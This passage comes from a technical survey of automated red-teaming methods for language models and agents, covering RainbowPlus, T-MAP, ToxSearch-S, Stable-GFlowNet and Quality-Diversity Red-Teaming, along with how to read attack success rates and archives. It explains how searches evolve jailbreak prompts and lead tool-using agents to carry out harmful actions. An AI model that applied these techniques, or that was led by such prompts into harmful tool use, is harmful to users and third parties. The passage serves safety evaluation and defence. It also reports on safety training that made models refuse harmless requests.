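On GPT-4.1 Nano, the newest target (2025), RainbowPlus had a success rate of only 6.0%, compared with 20.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 3.3% for sending the requests unchanged. Dang and colleagues suggest that RainbowPlus did poorly because it had no warm-up phase in which to build on earlier finds. That seems plausible, since every iteration started from a fresh HarmBench request and never from a prompt in the archive. For the same reason, we can't tell from this experiment's results, good or bad, whether keeping several elites helps the search.

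### T-MAP: learning from every attempt

T-MAP tests AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or a web browser. An attack on an agent can fail in more ways than an attack on a chatbot, because the agent may agree to do something harmful and then call a tool incorrectly, lack permission or stop halfway. T-MAP therefore grades attempts on four levels: refused, ended in an error, partly carried out, and fully carried out.

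T-MAP's grid has 64 cells, one for each combination of eight risk categories and eight attack styles. Each cell keeps one prompt and a record of the agent's actions. Outside the grid, T-MAP keeps a graph of tool calls, in which an arrow connects each tool to a tool that an agent used next. For every arrow, the graph stores how often that step worked, how often it failed, and why.

Every attempt updates the graph, even if the archive then rejects the prompt. A rejected prompt cannot become a parent, but the search still uses what the attempt revealed about the tools.

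T-MAP gives the mutator the graph and two diagnoses. One language model produces both, identifying what helped the parent succeed from the parent's record and what went wrong in the target cell from the record there. The diagnoses are generated anew in each iteration and not stored. The mutator then revises the prompt already in the target cell. Unlike in Rainbow Teaming, the parent contributes a description of its strategy but none of its wording, which may be why the archive's prompts share fewer words.

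In T-MAP, a candidate replaces a cell's elite if it scores at a higher level. If the levels are equal, a pairwise judge compares the two records and picks the one that came closer to causing the intended harm.

The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in five sandboxed environments, where the agent could run code, use Slack, use Gmail, control a browser or manage files. Apart from the single-attempt baseline, every method had 300 candidates per environment, or fewer than five per cell. The averages over the five environments were:

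| | Refused | Fully carried out |
|---|---|---|
| One fresh prompt per cell | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Repeated fresh prompts | 63.1% | 10.0% |
| Refinement within each cell | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Evolution in the style of Rainbow Teaming | 23.1% | 32.5% |
| T-MAP | 12.5% | 57.8% |

The archive from the Rainbow-style search had a self-BLEU of 0.45, against 0.25 for T-MAP. T-MAP also kept its advantage when the researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds, averaging about 55% against about 22% for the Rainbow-style search, so the single run in the table, if anything, favored the baseline.

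Removing the graph lowered the share of fully successful attacks from 58% to 46% and nearly doubled the share that ended in errors. Removing the diagnoses lowered the share of fully successful attacks to 50% and increased refusals. The graph seems to help the agent complete its actions, and the diagnoses seem to help get past its refusals, roughly as their designers intended.

T-MAP and the Rainbow-style baseline both kept one prompt per cell, so T-MAP's gains don't depend on a larger archive. Both methods had the same number of candidates, but T-MAP used more computation because it also called a language model to diagnose the records and update the graph. Using those extra calls to give the baseline more candidates might remove some of T-MAP's advantage. A full run cost between $3.85 and $13.67 per environment at the providers' prices, and the file system cost the most because its records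 were long.

The choice of attacking model mattered more than the graph or the diagnoses. In the code environment, DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 56% as the attacker, while four other models reached between 19% and 33%. Weaker models wrote poorer prompts and diagnoses, and models with more safety training often refused to write attacks. This supports the suspicion that the mutator may cause a search to stagnate even when the archive appears to be the cause.

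In a further test, T-MAP also outperformed the single-attempt and Rainbow-style baselines on all nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both recent at the time. Its graph seems particularly suited to agents with several sets of tools. When an attack could combine these sets, 46% of the distinct tool sequences T-MAP found did so, compared with 14% to 23% for the baselines.

### Near-duplicates

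Mouret and Clune point out that a cell may have infinitely many possible occupants. A cell with no limit on how many it keeps therefore never fills up, and the archive can grow for as long as the search runs without becoming more varied.

RainbowPlus is especially prone to this. Its 10,418 prompts for Ministral-8B came from at most 1,000 batches, so an average batch added about ten prompts with the same parent, risk category and attack style. The similarity filter in the pseudocode compares candidates only with their parent, so two candidates that differ by a single word could both enter the archive. Read literally, the pseudocode even lets the whole batch through if any one candidate is sufficiently unlike the parent, although the main text describes a filter that selects individual prompts.

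A stricter filter could compare each new prompt with every prompt already in its cell. With 104 prompts per cell, this means about 5,400 comparisons per cell and 540,000 across the grid. A program that counts shared words could make them quickly. But recognising that two differently worded prompts use the same trick would probably require a language model, and half a million extra calls would cost far more than the search.

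### Thinner selection

Dang and colleagues list richer material for evolution as the first benefit of their archive, but the search used few of the stored prompts as parents. RainbowPlus draws one parent per iteration, and 900 iterations remained after the 100 seeds, so at most 900 of the 10,418 stored prompts, or under 9%, could have been parents. If the archive grew steadily, a prompt stored at iteration 100 had about a 20% chance of being chosen before the end of the run, and one stored at iteration 500 had about a 7% chance.

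The algorithm also draws parents from all stored prompts at once, so a cell with 300 prompts supplies 30 times as many parents as a cell with ten. As a result, the search builds mostly on attacks on subjects where the target is weak, although a developer most needs it to build on attacks on subjects where the target is strong. Deep grids avoid this by choosing a cell first and then a solution inside it. Flageat and Cully consider the first step crucial because it gives all parts of the grid an equal chance of being chosen.

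Within a cell, the search could also favour prompts with a good record as parents. *Monte Carlo Elites* (2021) treats parent selection as a multi-armed bandit problem. It values a solution by how often its offspring survive and adds a bonus for solutions that the search has rarely chosen. On three test problems, every version that favoured new or rarely chosen solutions beat uniform choice on all measures. Records that covered a whole cell, including its past elites, were more robust than records for individual solutions. Cell-level records would suit a large archive of prompts, where almost every individual prompt has no record.

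### What to remove

Unlike Rainbow Teaming, RainbowPlus discards a candidate that scores below the 0.6 threshold even if its cell is empty. On a resistant target, where few prompts reach 0.6, it could therefore lose stepping stones that a single-elite archive would keep. An easy remedy would be to let the best candidate so far occupy an otherwise empty cell until one passes the threshold.

A threshold can also remove too little. Once a prompt enters RainbowPlus's archive, it stays for good, and a prompt that scored 0.61 is as likely to become a parent as one that scored 0.99, so the search gets no more selective as it goes on. Limiting the number of prompts per cell would restore some competition, but would require a rule for what to delete when a cell is full. Ruby Teaming deletes the oldest entry in its memory, and deep grids delete an entry at random.

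Deleting the lowest scorer from a full cell can defeat the purpose of keeping several prompts. For example, a cell with room for three prompts might have four candidates. Three are rewordings of the same role play and score 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93, while the fourth uses a different approach and scores 0.75. Deleting the lowest scorer leaves three versions of one attack. Deleting the lower scorer of the two most similar prompts keeps both approaches, as long as the similarity measure can recognise a rewording.

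The rule only needs to determine which prompts remain available as parents. A log can keep the others for the final dataset, so even a small limit on each cell need not make that dataset smaller.

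## Methods without a fixed grid

A search can keep different kinds of attack apart without a grid defined in advance. It can group similar prompts as it runs, or it can train a model to write varied attacks, which stores what the search has learned in the model rather than in a set of prompts. A kind of attack that nobody listed can then survive, with more than one example. The search still needs some way to decide which prompts count as different.

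### Species

In evolutionary computation, a species is a group of similar solutions that compete and breed mainly with one another. Species form during the search, and they can merge or stop reproducing. Onkar Shelar and Travis Desell, of the Rochester Institute of Technology, tested the idea on prompts in three 2026 papers. Their system, ToxSearch-S, adds species to ToxSearch, their earlier search with a single population.

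Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, described the first version in January. Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, a model from 2024, serves as both mutator and target. Fitness is the toxicity score, from 0 to 1, that Google's Perspective API gives the target's response, reduced by 15% if the response looks like a refusal. The distance between two prompts u and v is

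d(u, v) = 0.7 · (1 − cos(u, v)) / 2 + 0.3 · ‖s(u) − s(v)‖ / √8

Here cos(u, v) is the cosine similarity of the prompts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the prompts' meaning. The vector s(u) holds eight scores that Perspective gives the response to u. If two prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.4 and the scaled difference between their responses is 0.1, the distance is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.24.

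Each species has a leader, its fittest member. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader if the distance to that leader is below 0.25, so the two prompts in the example could share a species. A prompt that isn't close enough to any leader goes into a reserve pool of up to 500 prompts, where five or more similar prompts can form a new species. Two species merge if their leaders come within 0.25 of each other. A species stops supplying parents if it has supplied them for seven generations without improving.

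A species holds at most 25 prompts and drops the least toxic one when it exceeds that limit. It therefore resembles a cell that has 25 places and a movable centre. Rewordings of one strong attack can still displace a different attack.

Over five runs, the most toxic response that ToxSearch-S found scored 0.73, compared with 0.47 for plain ToxSearch, though another passage contradicts this by giving the maximum as 1.0. ToxSearch-S also covered more topics. Both searches ran for 50 generations but may not have used the same number of prompts, and each maximum depends on a single response.

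### An equal budget

The advantage disappeared in June, when Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, compared ToxSearch-S with ToxSearch and with RainbowPlus, which used its usual grid of risk categories and attack styles. Each method had 1,000 evaluations and seven runs. ToxSearch-S had the lowest median peak toxicity, but the differences in peak were not statistically significant. Its best score so far, summed over the run, was significantly lower than that of each of the other two methods. Shelar and Desell call this "lower cumulative search pressure", which in a search for toxic responses means slower progress.

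Two measures of variety among each run's 50 most toxic prompts ranked RainbowPlus and ToxSearch-S in opposite orders. RainbowPlus's prompts were further apart in meaning on average, and each of its seven runs scored higher on this measure than every ToxSearch-S run. ToxSearch-S produced more clusters, where a cluster needs at least three prompts close together. The average distance seems the better guide for red-teaming, because 50 entirely different attacks would form no clusters. ToxSearch-S did not differ significantly from plain ToxSearch on either measure, so the experiment provides little evidence that the species themselves added variety.

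The comparison also doesn't settle whether a grid is better than species. RainbowPlus rewrites whole sentences, while many of ToxSearch-S's mutations change only a word or two, and Shelar and Desell suggest that this partly explains RainbowPlus's wider spread. They also think that 1,000 evaluations were too few for the species to mature.

Of the three papers, only this one compares species with a grid at an equal budget. The grid method it uses, RainbowPlus, keeps many prompts per cell. None of the three tests species against MAP-Elites with one elite per cell.

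The June paper also shows how much the species depend on settings. Among the 100 starting prompts, the median difference was 0.434 in meaning but only 0.022 in responses. With the chosen weights of 0.7 for meaning and 0.3 for responses, the responses contributed less than 0.01 to a typical distance of 0.31, and the prompts formed seven species. They formed none with all the weight on meaning, and ten with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Shifting weight towards the responses mostly shrinks every distance, which has much the same effect as loosening the threshold.

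Shelar and Desell ran ToxSearch-S as a single process and then with two or four workers that generated and tested prompts in parallel. Four workers cut the median run from 12.8 hours to 4.0 without a reliable change in peak toxicity. But the median number of species at the end rose from 19 to 40, and the final count ranged from 4 to 52 across all 21 runs. No two species ever merged. A developer therefore can't treat the number of species as the number of ways the target fails.

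### What counts as similar

In November, Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, varied the grouping itself. They used two measures of distance. One compares embeddings, as before but without the responses. The other uses a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, and treats two prompts as close if each seems to imply the other:

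d(p, q) = 1 − ½ · [P(p implies q) + P(q implies p)]

They combined each measure with two grouping rules. The leader rule works much as before, with a cap of 25 prompts per species, but two prompts are enough to start one. The chain rule, an incremental version of a clustering method called DBSCAN, joins prompts through a series of close neighbours. If A is close to B and B is close to C, all three can share a species even if A and C have little in common. The chain rule has no cap and never removes a prompt.

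Shelar and Desell first applied the four combinations to 3,139 stored prompts and checked how many ended up in a species about a different topic. They then ran each combination ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run. They again used Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, with an OpenAI moderation score for illicit content as fitness. The baseline was ToxSearch without species. The last two columns give medians at the end of these runs.

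| Distance | Grouping | Off-topic prompts, stored set | Species | Mean fitness of top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leader | 0.14% | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Chain | 1.7% | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Leader | 6.6% | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication | Chain | 80.6% | 2 | 0.80 |
| None | None | | | 0.60 |

The combination of implication and chains put nearly every grouped prompt into one species, and four of its ten runs produced only one species. It still tied for the highest fitness, so separate species can't be what raised its score. The score may be high because the chain rule never discards a prompt, while the leader rule removes some from the pool of parents. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two rules differ in several ways. The difference in fitness between them was also too uncertain to rank them. With embeddings, its 95% interval ran from −0.11 to 0.22.

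The groups affected which topics survived. With embeddings and chains, 21 species had a best prompt scoring at least 0.9, and they covered 20 topics. With implication and chains, 70 ungrouped prompts scored that high but covered only seven topics, and 34 of them traced back to a single starting question about attacking databases. Yet the 50 best prompts grew more alike over time in every set-up, and neither grouping rule consistently slowed this.

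### Sampling in proportion to reward

Perez and colleagues trained a red model by reinforcement learning, and it converged on one question. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, has a different training target. Instead of looking for the prompt with the highest reward, the model learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward:

π(y) = R(y) / Z

Here π(y) is the probability that the model writes prompt y, R(y) is the reward, and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. If only three prompts existed, with rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the model should write them 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. A model trained by reinforcement learning without a penalty for narrowness would write the first one every time.

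Nobody can add up the reward of every possible prompt, so the usual method has the model learn an estimate of Z, which makes training unstable. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, remove Z by comparing prompts in pairs:

loss = [log(π(y₁) / π(y₂)) − log(R(y₁) / R(y₂))]²

If two prompts have rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, the loss is zero when the model writes the first three times as often as the second. Kwon and colleagues prove that, if every reward is positive and the model can write every prompt, the average loss reaches zero only when the model matches the intended distribution exactly.

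They add two filters. One excludes pairs with similar rewards, since the difference may be noise. The other gives no reward to a prompt if its seven least likely tokens are too improbable on average, which rules out gibberish that a safety classifier happens to score as harmful. Without any such constraint, training produced no successful attacks.

The attacker was Qwen2.5-1.5B and the target was its instruction-tuned version, both small models from 2024. Each method supplied 1,024 prompts. A prompt counted as successful if Llama Guard 3's harm score, averaged over five responses, was above 0.5. Kwon and colleagues then grouped the successful prompts by meaning and counted the clusters.

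| | ASR | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 91.7% | 3 |
| Ordinary GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

The 66.1% success rate given for Rainbow Teaming is probably a mistake. A separate breakdown counts 38 successes in its 1,024 prompts, or 3.7%, and Kwon and colleagues describe the rate as low in their discussion. If 3.7% is right, nearly every successful prompt from Rainbow Teaming was a different attack. Stable-GFlowNet found more kinds of attack in total but repeated itself more, with about seven prompts per cluster. Kwon and colleagues combined repeated runs of Rainbow Teaming to reach 1,024 prompts, so they matched the number of prompts but not the effort spent on the search.

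Much of the gain over the ordinary GFlowNet came from the gibberish filter. In single comparisons, replacing the usual penalty with this filter raised the number of clusters from 14 to 67 with the old loss. Switching to the new loss raised it to 108, and also ignoring similar rewards raised it to 121. Subtracting a batch average instead of comparing pairs gave 106, so comparing pairs matters mainly because it allows similar rewards to be ignored.

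To compare the methods as sources of safety training data, Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the target to refuse each method's prompts, then attacked every copy with every method. No method succeeded more than 0.75% of the time against the model trained on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts, but Stable-GFlowNet still succeeded 83% of the time against the model trained on Rainbow Teaming's. The fine-tuned models did about as well as before on a general knowledge test, but such a test doesn't show whether they had begun to refuse harmless requests.

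The prompts also worked on some models that the attacker had never trained against. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, from 2025, about half of the prompts succeeded, and the successful ones formed 90 clusters. The table gives the success rate as 0.51%, but that would be about five prompts, too few to form 90 clusters.

However, sampling in proportion to reward favors tricks with many effective wordings, because each wording gets its own share. If one trick has 9,000 effective wordings and another has 1,000 equally effective ones, the first gets 90% of the samples. A grid would give each trick its own cell, provided the designer had thought of both. Stable-GFlowNet's attacks fell into only seven of Llama Guard 3's 14 risk categories, and violent crime was the most common.

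### Training towards chosen behaviours

Wang and colleagues, in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, deal with neglected categories by putting the grid into the reward. Their attackers are not free of a taxonomy, since they work with 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. But the search trains models instead of evolving an archive. Four attackers, built on the small 2019 model GPT-2, each specialise in some of the styles. At every step, an attacker receives a risk category c and a style s and tries to write a prompt x that fits both. Its reward is

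r(c, s, x) = average over responses y of [P(c | x, y) · P(s | x) · r(x, y)]

The three factors are the probability that the harm belongs to the chosen category, the probability that the prompt has the chosen style, and the probability that the response is unsafe. A prompt that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 gets a reward of 0.65. If the response is just as unsafe but the harm probably belongs to another category, the first factor might be 0.1, and the reward would drop to 0.07. Rainbow Teaming's judge does not penalize this kind of category mismatch.

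The attackers train with an ordinary GFlowNet and learn partly from a store of earlier prompts. This store is a multi-elite archive. When a cell is full, a new prompt replaces the least harmful prompt in that cell if the new one scores higher. To measure the results, Wang and colleagues sort the generated prompts into an ordinary MAP-Elites archive, which they use only for scoring. The table gives the QD-score, which can't exceed 154, followed by coverage.

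| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1, 40% | 53.2, 66% | 60.0, 46% |
| Ruby Teaming | 45.5, 58% | 74.8, 82% | 64.6, 54% |
| GFlowNet | 80.2, 74% | 77.0, 75% | 101.3, 80% |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 102.2, 96% | 93.9, 98% | 130.2, 98% |

The new method improved on the GFlowNet's QD-score by filling more cells. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 22 percentage points more of the grid, but its attacks were no stronger. Dividing each QD-score by the number of filled cells gives an average elite score of about 0.69 for the new method and 0.70 for the GFlowNet. The other two targets show much the same pattern.

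The method has an advantage here because its training used the same labels as the evaluation. Wang and colleagues checked this by having a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, relabel the styles. The QD-scores fell slightly, but their method stayed ahead on all three targets. Llama Guard 3 still supplied the harm scores for both training and evaluation, so the attackers may have learned to exploit its mistakes.

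The comparison with Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming is weaker. Wang and colleagues gave the trained attackers equal numbers of evaluations, but they don't clearly state that the two archive methods received as many. A trained attacker can also keep writing prompts until it fills a cell, which a finished archive cannot do. In a separate ablation, storing earlier prompts by cell improved both measures even without the new reward. That supports sorting stored prompts by behaviour, but the experiment did not vary how many prompts a cell could hold.

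### Local competition without cells

The algorithms described so far replace the grid with learned groups or a trained model. Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Dominated Novelty Search*, keep a stored population and change only how its members compete. They start by observing that MAP-Elites is an ordinary genetic algorithm with altered fitness scores. The best solution in each cell keeps its score, every other solution in the cell gets minus infinity, and the algorithm then keeps the top N solutions. Any other rule for altering the scores gives a different quality-diversity algorithm.

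In Dominated Novelty Search, a solution does well if it is fitter than its neighbours or its descriptor is far from those of fitter solutions. Suppose each prompt has one descriptor, a number between 0 and 1, and the population has room for two prompts.

| Prompt | Descriptor | Fitness | Distance to nearest fitter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.95 | none is fitter |
| B | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
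| C | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

A survives because nothing scores higher, and C because everything that scores higher is far from it. B scores almost as high as A but adds little variety, so it is removed. A grid with a boundary at 0.41 would have put A and B in separate cells and kept both.

The method from Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues needs neither fixed boundaries nor a distance threshold like the 0.25 in ToxSearch-S. It also works with descriptors far too long for an ordinary grid, such as the 60 numbers that record a simulated robot's path in one test problem. They report that it performs significantly better than existing algorithms on standard quality-diversity benchmarks, and that the advantage holds when descriptors have many dimensions or are learned during the run.

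Nobody appears to have published a test of the algorithm on adversarial prompts. It requires comparing the fitness of any two prompts, so a judge that compares responses only within a cell would not be enough. Saturated scores would also be a problem. If Llama Guard gives ten near-copies a score of 1.0, no prompt can be fitter than they are, and all ten could survive unless the algorithm had a rule for ties. Embeddings could serve as descriptors, but then the choice of embedding model would determine which attacks count as different, much as it does for species.

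### Reading the results

A grid is easier to read than any of these alternatives because its rows stay the same from one run to the next, so a developer can compare the fraud row before and after a patch. ToxSearch-S has to label each species afterwards by its most distinctive words, and the labels of the most toxic species in the June experiments seldom repeated from run to run. A trained attacker produces a stream of prompts with no map, and training it takes time. Kwon and colleagues' runs with small models took between 2 and 2.5 hours on four consumer graphics cards, but Wang and colleagues' larger runs took about 48 hours.

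The search and the report don't have to use the same structure, though. Mouret and Clune ran algorithms that had no grid and sorted their output into one afterward, and Wang and colleagues score their attackers in the same way. A developer could let species or a trained model find the attacks, log all of them, and then have a classifier sort them into named categories. Prompts that fit no category would be worth reading first, since a search confined to the grid might never have kept them. Categories that stayed empty would need a second search aimed at them, because the first may simply never have tried them.

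## What a filled archive shows about the tested model

A working prompt in an archive proves that the target can fail in a particular way. Anyone can send the prompt again and read the answer, so the finding doesn't depend on how the search worked or where the designer drew the cells. One working prompt in the fraud row is enough to disprove a developer's belief that the model never helps with fraud.

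The number of working prompts in an archive is a poor measure of how often users will meet such failures. That frequency depends on what people ask, whereas the search tries tens of thousands of candidates and keeps the worst. A model that fails in only five of 100 cells, but on plain questions that thousands of people ask every day, would harm more ordinary users than one that fails in 90 cells only on elaborate prompts that nobody would write by accident. Estimating the frequency would take a sample of real conversations.

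Cells without a working attack are harder to interpret, because either the model is robust there or the search was too weak. Suppose 50 of 100 cells contain a weakness and the search finds 70% of them. The archive then has 35 vulnerable cells and 65 that look safe, but 15 of those 65 (23%) are vulnerable. If the search finds only 30% of the weaknesses, the figure rises to 41%. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* shows this happening in practice on three target models, where Rainbow Teaming left between 34% and 60% of the grid empty and the paper's own method left at most 4%.

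Running the search twice gives a rough estimate of how many vulnerable cells it misses. If one run finds working attacks in 60 cells, another finds them in 50, and 40 cells appear in both, the second run found two thirds of the first run's cells. If it also found two thirds of all vulnerable cells, there are about 75, five more than the two runs found together. This estimate is probably too low, because both runs tend to find the easy cells and neither can find an attack the mutator can't write.

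An archive of single-turn English prompts can't rule out failures in long conversations or in Hindi. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that conversations of several turns mostly led to more harmful outputs, and that safety training in English did not readily carry over to other languages.

### One archive, several success rates

Two archives with the same attack success rate (ASR) can describe very different models. These three invented archives all use a grid of 100 cells:

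| Archive | Prompts | Successes | ASR per prompt | Cells with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell | 100 | 90 | 90% | 90 |
| Many prompts, spread evenly | 10,000 | 8,000 | 80% | 100 |
| Many prompts, bunched together | 10,000 | 8,000 | 80% | 5 |

In the second archive, every cell holds 100 prompts, of which 80 work. In the third, five cells hold 1,600 working prompts each, and the other 95 hold the 2,000 prompts that don't work. The first archive has the highest attack success rate, but the second has working prompts in more cells. The 8,000 working prompts in the third may exploit only a handful of weaknesses.

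ASR per prompt is useful for estimating how much of an archive will work as test or training data, but deleting failed prompts raises it without any new discovery. ASR per cell, the share of cells with at least one working prompt, is a better guide to how widely the model fails. But it rises with the number of prompts a cell can hold, because each extra prompt is another chance of success.

A third measure is the share of requests on a fixed list for which at least one rewrite works, as in the HarmBench test by Dang and colleagues. If each of ten rewrites had an independent 15% chance of working, about 80% of the requests would succeed (1 − 0.85¹⁰). Using a fixed list makes it easier to compare methods, but only if they get the same number of attempts per request.

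Even within one archive, the ASR can depend on which prompts are counted. For Llama-3.1-8B, with starting prompts from Do-Not-Answer, RainbowPlus had an ASR of 71% over all its stored prompts but 89% over the top prompt in each cell. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on comparisons of unlike quantities. Comparing RainbowPlus's 89% with another method's average over every prompt would be an example.

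Leaving empty cells out of the denominator can also hide an improvement. Munshi and colleagues tested a defence that rewrites each prompt before Llama-3-8B receives it. Without the defence, the search filled 394 of the 625 cells, and 370 of those (93.9%) were vulnerable. With it, the search filled about 117 cells (18.7% of the total), and 91.5% of those were vulnerable. The rate per filled cell barely changed, although the number of vulnerable cells fell from 370 to about 107. As the researchers emphasise, regions of failure persist under such defences, but they also report that only 27% of the originally vulnerable cells stayed vulnerable.

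### What the other measures miss

Coverage depends on the search and on the archive's rule for filling empty cells, so it isn't a property of the model alone.

The QD-score adds up the fitness of all filled cells, so it mixes the number of cells with the severity of the responses. Ninety cells with a fitness of 0.5 and fifty with 0.9 both give a score of 45. If a response counts as harmful only above 0.5, the first archive contains no failures and the second contains fifty. On Munshi and colleagues' maps, GPT-5-Mini had a higher QD-score than GPT-OSS-20B even though it had no vulnerable cells.

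The scoring formula may explain why every method, including random prompting, peaked at exactly 0.50 on GPT-5-Mini. Half of the score comes from two judges' votes on whether the response is unsafe, and half from their average confidence, so a response that neither judge calls unsafe can't score above 0.50. The average score of 0.47 would make sense if the judges were reporting about 94% confidence that the responses were *safe*. In that case, most of the QD-score came from the judges' confidence that the model had refused.

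Self-BLEU compares only the wording of prompts, so a hundred varied prompts that the target refuses can score as well as a hundred that work. It also rates one trick reworded many times as more diverse than one template used to ask about weapons, fraud and self-harm, although the answers to those three questions may reveal different gaps in the model's training.

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* also plots an archive profile, which shows the share of the archive that scores above each possible harm threshold. This would separate the ninety mild cells from the fifty severe ones. The profile still relies on the judge's scores, and it counts near-copies in different cells separately.

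### Human checks on Rainbow Teaming's archives

All these measures depend on the judge usually being right. In 2024, Samvelyan and colleagues checked this on 100 prompt-response pairs from archives built against the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2-chat. Four of the researchers labelled each response as safe or unsafe, without knowing how GPT-4 and Llama Guard had rated it or which archive it came from.

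The human annotators agreed with one another 83% of the time and with GPT-4 81% of the time. For Llama Guard the figure was 78%. These rates look nearly equal, but much of the agreement would occur by chance. Two people who each labelled a random 70% of responses as unsafe would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the remaining gap the raters close:

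kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On this scale, the humans scored roughly 0.60 with one another, 0.56 with GPT-4 and 0.44 with Llama Guard. GPT-4 could therefore replace a human annotator nearly as well as another human could, while Llama Guard was noticeably worse. The ASR also depended on the judge. For the same 100 responses, it was 66% with GPT-4, 70% with the humans and 77% with Llama Guard.

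The cybersecurity archives were a harder test because the search had used the same kind of automated evaluator that later counted the successes. That evaluator accepted every prompt, while human experts accepted 94% for Llama 2-chat 7B, 92% for CodeLlama 7B, and 80% for both Llama 2-chat 70B and CodeLlama 34B. The last two models made up the evaluator, so they may have been poor judges of their own responses. But the experts checked only one archive per target, so the lower rates for these two models could be a coincidence.

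### Trying an archive on another model

Samvelyan and colleagues also tested the prompts in each finished archive on models other than the one it was built to attack. They collected four responses to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if Llama Guard judged any of them unsafe. Each row of the table covers the archives built against one model, and each column gives their attack success rate (ASR) on one tested model.

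| Built against | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B v1.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, the archives kept about half of their original ASR on a new model, but the results ranged from 1% to 93%. Prompts generally transferred better from safer models to less safe ones than the reverse. This is probably because crude attacks are enough to break a weak model, so a search against it can succeed without finding subtle ones.

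A developer who tested Llama 2-chat 7B using only Mistral's archives would have measured an ASR of 1% and might have thought the model almost unbreakable. A search aimed at Llama 2-chat 7B reached 95%. A fixed archive is therefore a useful check for known failures, but a low ASR on one is weak evidence of safety.

### Training on the archive

The fine-tuning experiment in the Rainbow Teaming paper shows the same gap. The team built 15 archives, with 1,500 prompts in total, against Llama 2-chat 7B. They used 12 archives for training and held back three. Llama 2-chat 70B wrote safe refusals to the 1,200 training prompts, and the team fine-tuned the 7B model on the resulting prompt-refusal pairs.

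| Test of Llama 2-chat 7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out archives, by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| Held-out archives, by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| PAIR on JailbreakBench, by Llama Guard | 14% | 0% |
| Fresh Rainbow Teaming search, by GPT-4 | 92% | 39% |

About one of the 300 held-out prompts still worked after training, as judged by GPT-4. But the held-out prompts closely resembled the training data. The same mutator had written both sets for the same 100 cells, and the search had selected both for their effect on the model before training. The result shows that the model learned to refuse attacks of this kind, including ones it had not seen.

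The fresh search is the stronger test because it attacks the model as it is after training. When an old trick stops working, the search can drop it and build on whatever still succeeds, as a determined attacker would. It found working prompts for about 39 of the 100 cells, most of which a developer relying on the held-out test would have considered safe. The same kind of search had reached 92% before training, so training clearly helped. But the 39% comes from one search of 2,000 iterations with a familiar mutator and grid, and a longer run or a different mutator might find more. Samvelyan and colleagues expect repeated rounds of searching and training to lower the rate further, but they did not test this.

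A model's ASR can also fall because the model refuses too much. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw this in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, where they trained a small model to reason about whether a request is safe. In early reinforcement-learning runs with only harmful prompts, the model began to refuse harmless and ambiguous requests as well. Samvelyan and colleagues trained only on adversarial prompts paired with refusals, so the same could have happened to their model.

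The checks are partly reassuring. The model's score fell only from 22.4% to 21.9% on a test of school mathematics and from 41.2% to 40.5% on one of general knowledge, and a reward model's rating of its helpfulness fell from 0.518 to 0.513. But the first two tests contain few questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and an overcautious model gets those wrong. The fresh search does show that the model had not learned to refuse everything.

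### Use by developers, and newer models

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta lists Rainbow Teaming among several ways it generated extra adversarial examples for safety fine-tuning. Others included prompting a model with carefully written instructions and mutating seed prompts to reflect new kinds of attack. Most of the safety data came from people working for outside vendors. The report doesn't give the number of Rainbow Teaming prompts or measure their effect separately, so the safety of the Llama 3 models is not evidence for the method.

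To guard against overcautious training, Meta collected borderline prompts, which resemble adversarial ones but deserve a helpful answer. It tracked how often the model wrongly refused harmless requests as well as how often it broke the safety rules. It also found that the quality of safety data mattered more than its quantity. This counts against judging an archive by its size, since ten thousand prompts of uneven quality could be worth less than a few hundred good ones.

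Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University ran Rainbow Teaming against their own partly trained model, built from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and took 800 prompts from the run. These made up 40% of their pool of harmful prompts for reinforcement learning. They mixed in harmless and ambiguous requests, with a separate reward for helpful answers. The final model balanced safety and helpfulness better than some models several times its size, but this result reflects the whole training process, and it is unknown how much the archive contributed.

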